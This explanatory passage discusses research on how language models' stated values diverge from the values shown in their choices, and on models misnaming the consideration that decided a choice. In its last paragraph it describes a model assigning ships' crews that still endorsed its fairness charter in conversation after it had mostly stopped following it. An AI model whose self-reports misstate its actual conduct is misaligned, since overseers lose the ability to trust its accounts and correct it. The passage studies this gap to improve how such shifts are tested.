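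Part of the gap between the values models state and the values their choices reflect comes from forcing them to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values through abstract comparisons, then inferred a second ranking from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one value in every abstract comparison, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could also answer that the values were equal or that it depended on the situation, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because weak preferences no longer counted. When models could avoid choosing in the dilemmas too, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero. Putting a model's own stated ranking in the prompt did not reliably bring its choices into line.

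Models also have trouble identifying which consideration decided their choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between options that differed in four attributes, such as the safety and efficacy of two drugs. A simple formula that gave each attribute a fixed weight predicted 80% of the choices, so the models' priorities were fairly stable. But the attribute a model named as most important was the most influential one in the formula only 61% of the time. By a rough calculation, randomly naming an attribute on which the chosen option was better would match about half the time.

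Testing a model only by asking about its values can therefore overstate how far training has shifted them. The model that assigned ships' crews, for example, still endorsed its fairness charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following the charter. To find out whether labels have shifted a leaning, researchers need cases where the old and new leanings lead to different choices.
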